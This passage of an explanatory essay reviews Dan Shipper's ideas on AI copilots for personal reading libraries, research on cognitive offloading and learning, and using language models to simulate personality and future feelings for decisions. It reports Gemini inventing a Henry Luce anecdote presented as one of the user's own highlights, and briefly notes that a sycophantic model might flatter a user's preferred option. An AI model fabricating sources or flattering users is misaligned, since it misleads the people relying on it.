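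But organizing still has some uses. A model can't tell which saved articles the owner never read or thought were wrong unless the owner has marked them. Tags also give complete lists. A journalist at Platformer described in 2026 how he tags news links in his daily journal, so that one click on "Labor" shows every story he has saved on the subject. A similarity search returns the closest matches, and the user can't see what it missed.

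### The Henry Luce anecdote

Shipper tested part of the idea in *I Spent a Week With Gemini Pro 1.5* (February 2024). Google had given him early access to the model, which could process a million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. He was writing about what he calls "I can do it myself" syndrome, in which people avoid ChatGPT because they think they can do the job faster or better themselves. He compares them to new managers who end up doing most of their staff's work.

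Shipper wanted an anecdote to open the piece. He gave Gemini his highlights from Readwise, an app that collects the passages a person marks while reading, and asked it to find one. Gemini's context window was large enough for all the highlights, so he didn't need retrieval to pick out a few first. Gemini found a story about Henry Luce, the co-founder of *Time*. Shipper called it "perfect" and said he couldn't have found a better one. He was especially pleased that it came from his own reading and reflected his taste.

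After the essay appeared, the pseudonymous writer Gwern and other commenters on the forum Hacker News pointed out that the anecdote was made up. Shipper went through his highlights and couldn't find the quotation. In a correction, he wrote that the general idea is true, since Luce did run both the editorial and business sides of *Time*, and that users need to check Gemini's work.

The correction doesn't go far enough. The essay's introduction still credits Gemini with choosing a highlight, and a later passage still calls Gemini "the perfect example" of why a personal store of reading is valuable. The case is better evidence of a problem with the whole idea. A copilot is most useful for passages its user has forgotten, which are also the ones the user is least likely to notice are fake. Shipper judged the anecdote by how well it fit his essay, but an invented anecdote can fit better than a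 real one.

It also counts against one of his reasons for building a library. He wrote that a copilot "won't be able to reference anything that you haven't looked at." But putting highlights into the context window doesn't remove what the model learned in training, or stop it from making up something similar. A developer could mostly fix this by numbering the highlights, having the model reply only with a number, and displaying the stored text. The model then couldn't change the words, though it might still pick a poor highlight.

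Shipper's other test in the essay is more convincing, because he knew the answer. He had been reading Chaim Potok's novel *The Chosen*, in which a softball hits a boy named Reuven in the eye, and he asked ChatGPT what a teammate first says to Reuven afterwards. ChatGPT answered incorrectly from memory but got it right once it had the text of the book. When he asked for a summary of the first two sections, ChatGPT had to rely on retrieved chunks of the book, and its summary was correct but vague. Gemini read the whole book and included key plot points that ChatGPT had left out.

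### What came of the forecast

Shipper expected the copilot to arrive "over the next year or two," which means by March 2025. When Every republished the essay in autumn 2024, Kate Lee called it prescient, and much of it was.

Models can now take in years of highlights at once and answer questions about a person's own documents. One reader commented under the republished essay that NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about documents the user uploads, was the closest thing yet to what Shipper had described. Claude Code, which Shipper uses on his meeting notes, can also go through a folder of saved articles. Lenny Rachitsky recalls in Lenny's Newsletter that Shipper was early in saying that people were overlooking Claude Code's uses outside programming, such as sorting a hard drive. ChatGPT can also draw on a user's past conversations, though that is not the same as remembering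 the books the user has read.

Some tools also help as the user types, but they mostly work from what is already on the page. Cotypist, a Mac program, completes the user's sentences. *Copilot auto completion*, an add-on for the notes app Obsidian, sends the model the text around the cursor and asks it to fill the gap. To reduce costs, the add-on waits for the end of a sentence, a new line or a list item. Eugene Yan's *Obsidian-Copilot* is closer to Shipper's idea because it retrieves passages from the user's own notes and journal, but it is a prototype.

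No widely used product seems to have access to everything its user has read and offer the right passage, unasked, in whatever program they are typing in. Shipper had named three obstacles to this, which were small context windows, worries about privacy, and the difficulty of making suggestions that help more than they annoy. Only the first has mostly gone away. Another obstacle, which he didn't list, is that a lot of what people read is in printed books or in apps that don't share their text. He was right about people asking questions of a personal library, but too early in expecting software to offer passages from it unprompted.

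### Copilot and delegation

On Shipper's show, in an episode republished as *Using ChatGPT As a Copilot For Your Mind*, Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, distinguished between two ways of using AI. In copilot mode, a person stays in control of their work and asks AI for help when they notice it could be useful. In delegation mode, the model does the whole task, and the goal is output so consistent that nobody has to review every piece. Labenz said that delegating larger tasks on the spur of the moment didn't work yet, but he expected agents to make it possible within about a year.

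Shipper replied that people usually go wrong in writing by delegating it. He uses ChatGPT for small jobs instead. For an article on the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, he needed three or four sentences on utilitarianism. He had read a lot of Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, but would still have spent about three hours reviewing the subject. ChatGPT wrote a summary that he adjusted and put into his own voice. He also has it find an outline in a messy page of quotations, or suggest 50 metaphors, though he says 49 will be trash.

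The utilitarianism example works because Shipper already knew the subject and could tell whether the summary was right. Someone who had never read Singer could get the same summary with the same request, but they would be relying on the model for their understanding of the subject as well as for the typing.

Delegation has improved a lot since then. Shipper told Platformer in 2026 that Every had collected 30,000 of Kate Lee's edits, used them to write instructions for a copy-editing agent, and tested the agent on documents she had already edited. The agent now makes suggestions in a colleague's draft and learns from the changes Lee makes afterwards. Shipper had been trying to do this since GPT-3, and it had only just started to work, though the agent still can't do all of the copy editing.

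The copilot for the mind falls between the two modes. The user still writes the sentence, but the software identifies a passage from an old book as relevant to it. Seeing that connection is a large part of what people mean by understanding a book.

### Effort, memory and understanding

Handing a mental task to a tool is called cognitive offloading. It saves effort, but the effort may be what builds the skill or the memory. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, has students write policy memos for the exercise, though the world doesn't need the memos. He calls these assignments "gym tasks, not work tasks," in a passage that Willison quoted in July 2026.

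A reader of *The End of Organizing* objected similarly in the comments that people truly understand something when they put it in their own words. Shipper agreed, saying that he didn't see the software as "a replacement for understanding" but that it could remind people of something they had already understood. This claim is more modest than the one in the copilot essay, where he wrote that with such help "you don't need to worry so much about remembering what you read."

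The best-known evidence for the objection comes from the MIT Media Lab. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write essays in three sessions. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine, and a third used no tools. The researchers recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp and interviewed everyone afterwards. In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched: those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools, and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

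Brain connectivity, a measure of how much signals from different areas rise and fall together, was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools. The ChatGPT users felt less ownership of their essays and were worse at quoting from them minutes later. The researchers still found weaker connectivity when the ChatGPT users switched to writing without tools, and used the phrase "accumulation of cognitive debt" in the study's subtitle.

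That phrase is stronger than the study can support. *Comment on* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a study of this design would need about 159 people. It adds that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without making clear how they corrected for them, and that weaker connectivity might reflect lower motivation or a change of strategy. The search-engine group could also quote its essays as well as the group without tools, although relying on a tool was supposed to create the debt. The quoting result is still believable, but it isn't surprising that people can't quote sentences they didn't write, and quoting a sentence is a poor test of understanding an argument.

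A larger experiment suggests the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchains, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They chose at random which students could use AI. Those students wrote better essays, and on a test that everyone then took without AI, they scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. When tested a week later, again without AI, they were still 3.9 points ahead.

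How the students used AI seems to have mattered. Most of those who used it asked it to explain things, and their advantage lasted. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays that day but had no such advantage when they wrote alone a week later. This second finding is weak because it rests on only 9% of the users, probably fewer than ten people, who chose to work that way rather than being assigned to. The main result is much stronger than anything in the MIT study.

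It also came from a setting where both groups spent the same amount of time learning. Outside a laboratory, people often use AI to finish sooner. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students wrote code with AI and 26 without. On one task the AI group took about half as long. It scored 41% on a quiz about the work right afterwards, against 53% for the others. The gap was the same 48 hours later, which means the AI users had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. Once generative AI was available, students working unsupervised spent less time on the problems it could solve, and they did worse on later supervised questions.

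The study closest to Shipper's own problem is *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues. It involved over 400 students at seven English secondary schools, according to Schools Week. The students read two short history passages, one with a language model they could question and the other while taking notes, with or without the model. Three days later, they did better on the passages they had taken notes on.

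Shipper treats a note as something to find later, and by that standard most of his notes failed. But writing a note may have helped him remember the book even if he never looked at the note again, which is a good argument against calling time spent on notes wasted.

None of these experiments tests a copilot that brings back something its user has already read and understood. It might well help, since people can't use an idea that doesn't come to mind. But recalling something strengthens the memory of it, and software that always supplies the idea before the user tries to recall it would take away that practice. A cautious user could write down what they remember of a book before asking for the passage.

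### Writing as thinking

"I often don't know what I think until I write something," Shipper told Platformer, but he still uses AI throughout his writing. He says it doesn't matter whether he types the words, but "they have to be yours." When Casey Newton asked how they could be his if he hadn't typed them, Shipper replied by asking how they were his if he had accepted an editor's change. He applies a different standard to informational guides, for which Every often credits AI as a co-writer, partly because he expects AI agents to do much of the reading.

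The comparison with an editor works better for a sentence in a finished draft, when the writer has already worked out the argument, than for a first draft. If Shipper finds out what he thinks by writing, a model's draft reaches him before he knows, and he may settle for an argument that merely sounds right. He answers that a writer can sometimes work out what they think with an AI, and that doing this well takes a lot of time, which is plausible for someone who rejects 49 metaphors out of 50.

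It may be less true of people who are still learning. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant and later worked without it. The senior lawyers had improved, but the junior ones had not.

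## Using a language model to make decisions

Shipper uses language models to help him make decisions in two ways. He has ChatGPT apply other people's ideas to a problem, which requires a model that knows a lot. He also has Claude write a journal entry as him, as if he had already made a choice, to find out how he might feel about it. This requires a model that can imitate a particular person, an ability Shipper had tested on himself in 2023.

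### Borrowing from Charlie Munger

Every's *AI-assisted Decision-making* (October 2023) begins with a story about incentives. Federal Express moved all its packages between planes at one airport every night, and the night shift kept running late. Nothing helped until the company stopped paying by the hour and let the workers go home with full pay as soon as they finished. After that the packages went out on time. The investor Charlie Munger concluded that people should think about incentives before anything else.

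Munger's speech "The Psychology of Human Misjudgment" is full of ideas like this, and entrepreneurs collect them. One chief executive listened to the speech on the way to work for a year. Shipper complains that people forget the ideas when they have a decision to make, much as he forgets the books he has read. ChatGPT learned the ideas in training, so the user only has to remember to ask it.

Shipper demonstrates with a scene from the film *The Big Short*, in which the investor Michael Burry asks Goldman Sachs to take a $100 million bet against the US housing market. The bankers are sure he will lose, and they laugh when he leaves. Shipper asked ChatGPT for Burry's biography up to 2006 and a list of his strengths and weaknesses. Then he had it analyze the meeting using Munger's speech and pick the misjudgment that mattered most. ChatGPT pointed out that Burry had a record of good analysis,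 and that his awkward manner made him easy to dismiss. Shipper thinks this analysis might have led the bankers to double-check their assumptions.

For a real decision, Shipper suggests describing the situation in as much detail as possible and asking ChatGPT to break it down. The user then names a thinker whose ideas it should apply, such as Munger or the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and saves any questions that prove useful.

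The film is a poor test because ChatGPT's training data showed that Burry was right, even though the biography stopped at 2006. One could also use Munger's list to explain why a lone investor with $100 million at stake was fooling himself. A better test would use obscure deals with the names removed, including some in which the strange visitor was wrong. One reader commented that a real decision Shipper had faced would have been more convincing, and Shipper agreed.

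The procedure is still reasonable as a checklist, since someone who asks what everyone's incentives are will sometimes notice something new. But ChatGPT can only work with what the user tells it. A Federal Express manager who didn't connect pay with late packages might never have mentioned the hourly wage. Users could reduce this problem by having the model ask them for missing facts before it analyzes anything.

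Shipper also typed in a few observations about a founder who wanted him to invest, and got back a psychological profile that he found compelling. This use needs more caution, because a founder could lose an investment over an overconfident profile. According to Open Forum's *The ChatGPTherapist is in*, which discusses research on ChatGPT's estimates of personality, the model often gave estimates with high confidence when it had too little text to go on.

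### Custom instructions

ChatGPT's custom instructions are a short text that a user writes once and the model receives at the start of every new chat. Users describe themselves in one box and how ChatGPT should respond in the other. In Every's *Using ChatGPT Custom Instructions for Fun and Profit* (2023), Shipper compares the instructions to the file a politician reads before meeting a donor.

Shipper tested the instructions on a small decision, telling ChatGPT in one sentence that he was thinking about starting a course. Without the instructions, it gave generic advice about taking a course rather than creating one. With them, it replied with questions about how the course would fit with Every's other products, whether colleagues might contribute, and how he would find the time, given that he was "already grappling with being too opportunistic and dutiful."

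That last question thrilled Shipper, although he had told ChatGPT about the tendency himself. The question was useful because of its timing, since people rarely reread their own list of weaknesses just as a tempting project comes along.

Shipper's best instruction to ChatGPT addresses his agreeableness. He thinks he says yes too often because he is afraid of feeling guilty about letting people down, so he told it to ask him in complex situations with other people, "What would I do if I wasn't afraid of feeling guilty?" The question is easy to ask and doesn't depend on the model predicting anything. Its weakness is that it always pushes him toward saying no. Guilt is sometimes a sign that a person does owe somebody something, and someone who has learned to say no may need a different question.

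The writer Seth Godin, who credits Shipper with explaining the feature, published his own list in *ChatGPT for you* on Seth's Blog. One item, which suits decisions well, lets ChatGPT speculate freely as long as it flags the speculation.

### Journal entries from the future

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, calls a decision that is hard or impossible to reverse a one-way door. Shipper uses the term in Every's *Simulating One-way Door Decisions With AI* (2024). He argues that even in business, such a decision depends partly on how it will make a person feel, and that people predict this badly. Some founders sell a company expecting to be happy and end up depressed.

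He keeps his current decisions private, so his example is an old one. In 2020 he and Nathan Baschez were deciding whether to raise money for Every, and he often wrote about it in his journal. In 2024 he gave a batch of those entries to Claude and made three requests:

1. Find patterns in the entries that could help him make a breakthrough, and be honest, direct and specific.
2. Write a new entry, as him, about how he would feel after raising a small round of $700,000.
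3. Write another about how he would feel if they raised nothing.

Claude answered the first request by pointing to a fear of losing control and a conflict between growing fast for investors and building a slower company around craft. Shipper says his jaw dropped because the answer put into words things he had felt but couldn't express in 2020. The answer was a summary, which he considers the models' strength, and he could check it against the entries.

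In the other two requests, Shipper asks for a prediction. In the entry about raising $700,000, the imaginary Shipper is excited but worries about pressure to hit metrics. Every did raise a small round, and Shipper says the entry is strikingly similar to what he actually wrote. He felt pressure, and he gave up writing to run the business, which he thinks slowed its growth and made him less happy. The entry about raising nothing starts with a "huge wave of relief." Shipper thinks Claude is right about that too. He is glad to have the cash and the investors, but he felt some grief when he read the entry.

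The problem is that Shipper already knew how the decision had turned out when he picked the entries and judged Claude's answers, having lived with the result for more than three years. Claude may also have learned something about Every's fundraising in training, since Shipper writes about the company in public. And the entries contained most of the forecast. In 2020 he was afraid that investors would make him feel pressure, so when Claude wrote an entry in which he felt pressure, it was repeating his own correct prediction.

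There is no way to check whether Shipper would have felt relieved to turn down the money, because Every took it. Relief may well be what he would have felt that week, but a year later, without a cash cushion, he might have felt something else.

### A fair test

A fair test would have to start before the decision:

1. The person gives the model every journal entry up to that day, without choosing among them.
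2. The model predicts the person's mood, from 0 to 10, at one month, six months and a year after each option. The person and a close friend make the same predictions separately.
3. Someone else keeps the model's predictions sealed, because reading them could change both the choice and the feelings.
4. The person rates their mood on each date, and opens the predictions at the end.

The model should do better than the person, the friend, and a simple guess that the person will feel about the same as usual. It would have to do this over many decisions by many people, since a single success could be luck. Even then, the test could only score predictions about the option each person took. To learn about the other option, researchers would need cases decided by chance, such as a lottery for school places.

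### GPT-4 takes a personality test

Shipper trusts the invented entries because he thinks language models are "excellent personality simulators." His own evidence comes from Every's *Does GPT-4 Know Me Better Than My Girlfriend?* (May 2023).

Shipper took a personality test, then had GPT-4 predict his answers by taking the test as him, using profiles of him that it had written. For one profile, a version of GPT-4 with web access read his tweets in the role of an expert psychologist. Shipper found this profile perceptive but flattering, and noticed that it left out his fears and struggles, which he doesn't tweet about. For another, GPT-4 summarized seven pieces of text, including a summary of a therapy session, some randomly chosen notes, and a document about his life goals. He put a profile into the system message, which sets how the model behaves in a chat, and gave GPT-4 the questions.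 His girlfriend at the time also predicted his answers. GPT-4 came closest when it used the private material, his girlfriend came next, and random answers did worst.

The experiment is clever for a couple of days' work, but it covers only one man and his girlfriend. Shipper also built several profiles, and the best of them has an advantage over his girlfriend's single try.

A bigger problem is that the test treats Shipper's description of himself as the correct answer. GPT-4 had read pages of him describing himself, while his girlfriend had watched how he behaved. If he calls himself organized but she has seen that his desk is messy, she may lose points for an accurate answer. A reader made a similar objection in the comments, asking whether "Twitter Dan" was the same person as the real one.

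In his March 2024 essay on one-way doors, Shipper wrote that GPT-4 had beaten both his girlfriend and his mother "based only on my tweets." In 2023 he had credited the best score to his notes, journal entries, articles and therapy transcripts. He may have run the test again, but the two accounts give very different impressions of how much information a model needs.

### Personality from text

Researchers have since confirmed that models can infer personality from what people write. Most of these researchers measure the Big Five traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated these traits from Facebook posts. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means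 a perfect one.

Richer text seems to work better. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven models score people's personalities from video diaries or from recordings of whatever was on their minds. The scores agreed with people's self-ratings at least as well as ratings by friends and family usually do. They also predicted daily behavior and mental health, which is better evidence of their accuracy than matching a questionnaire.

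That sounds like Shipper's result with a larger sample, just over 160 people. The University of Michigan's press release on the study, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, suggests that AI may understand people better than their families do, though it also says that the study didn't directly test the models against friends or family. The comparison relies on how well friends and family have done in other research.

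### Simulating a thousand people

Inferring five traits is easier than predicting what someone will say about a new subject. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tested such predictions with 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each person for two hours about their life and views. A language model then used the transcript to answer survey questions as that person.

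On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model chose the person's own answer 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers only 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's best-known result, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Models that knew only a person's age, gender, race and politics reached 71% on the same measure. The revised version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* reports 83% for models given the two-hour interviews and 74% for models given only demographics, a difference of about nine points.

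The interviews helped less with predicting behavior. In games played for real money, models given the transcripts made errors about as large as those made by models given only the demographic facts.

The simulations did less well in a tougher study. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of 1,784 people by giving a model each person's answers to over 500 questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies, on subjects from politics to luxury goods. The researchers scored accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The researchers also used a correlation to measure how well the twins captured differences between people.

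| What the twin's answers drew on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A model that knew nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| A model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A model with over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the improvement over chance came from a model that had no information about the person. Shipper compared GPT-4 with chance and with his girlfriend, but not with GPT-4 given no information about him. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of his result came from the information about him and how much from GPT-4's training on people in general.

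Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got no better results. Stojanov (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, using 177 people and 91 psychological measures. Giving GPT-4o a person's Big Five scores as well as their demographics helped somewhat, but the simulations still reproduced differences between people only modestly.

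Shipper could reply that his journals contain more information about him than a questionnaire would. That may be true, but surveys, at 82%, did almost as well as interviews in the revised figures from Park and colleagues.

### From answers to feelings

Even a perfect score on a questionnaire wouldn't show that a model can predict how someone will feel after an event that hasn't happened. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a research plan for studying AI copies of people, calls the study by Park and colleagues the strongest evidence of its type, but notes that the study didn't follow people over time.

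Shipper himself had given a good reason for doubt. In Every's *Personality Simulation Is Coming* (2023), he imagines an "AI Dan" that predicts his replies to emails and lets him turn down his agreeableness, so that he stops accepting every invitation to coffee. He compares personality to a long-exposure photograph of a person moving around their living room. It shows where they usually are, but not where they will be at a given minute. Raising money from investors is a single event, and it also changes the life that the old journal entries describe.

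Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, using short texts in which US service workers described how they felt and rated the feeling. GPT-5 was good at judging current mood, and its estimates of how pleasant people felt had a correlation of 0.67 with their own ratings. But the researchers' best system for predicting how the next rating would change didn't use the text. In development tests of this prediction, a simple formula that used only the last rating reached 0.52, while a language model given people's texts and ratings reached at most 0.47.

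These were ordinary changes in mood, and a major decision might affect people in more predictable ways. But its effects should be harder to forecast from a journal, because the writer hasn't lived through them yet.

A deeper problem with Shipper's procedure is that if people predict their feelings badly, as he assumes, a journal kept before a decision is full of bad predictions. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how long both happiness and misery will last, partly because they don't allow for how well they will cope. A model that imitates the writer faithfully will make the same mistake. Shipper would probably learn more by having the model find what he wrote a year after earlier big decisions, or by asking other founders how they felt a year after raising money.

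### What a wrong forecast is good for

The best argument for the invented entries is that a reader's reaction to them is informative, even if the entries are inaccurate. Someone who has argued for weeks about how much money to raise may never have seriously pictured raising none, and an entry about that life makes them picture it. If Shipper had read about the wave of relief in 2020 and wished it were true, he would have learned something about what he wanted.

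*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) offers some experimental support for this. Its participants were 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were each torn between two options, such as graduate school and a job. Some of them just thought the decision over. Others talked for at least seven minutes with an AI version of themselves, 30 years older, that had taken one of the options. It had their aged face and a copy of their voice. One group met a future self for each option, plus a third for an option the system had invented from their goals and values. For example, someone choosing between medicine and engineering might also meet themselves as a professor of bioengineering.

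In that group, 20% (eight people) ended up preferring the invented option. Of those who thought alone, only 2.7% (one person) switched to an option outside their original two. These numbers are small, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that a simulation can introduce a new option that someone then takes seriously.

A language model can also sway people's decisions. Among those who met a future self for each of their own two options, 34% changed their minds, compared with 11% of those who thought alone. People who met only one future self tended to move toward its option, though this result was weaker. The researchers didn't test whether people made better decisions, and the conversations reduced people's inner conflict no more than thinking alone did. An invented life can evidently persuade people without being accurate, and a sycophantic model might make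 the option its user already prefers sound best.

The future selves in the study all described lives that had gone well, so no participant met one who regretted the choice. Anyone who copies Shipper's prompts can correct for this by asking for two entries per option, one in which it went well and one in which it went badly. They can then ask for an option they haven't thought of.
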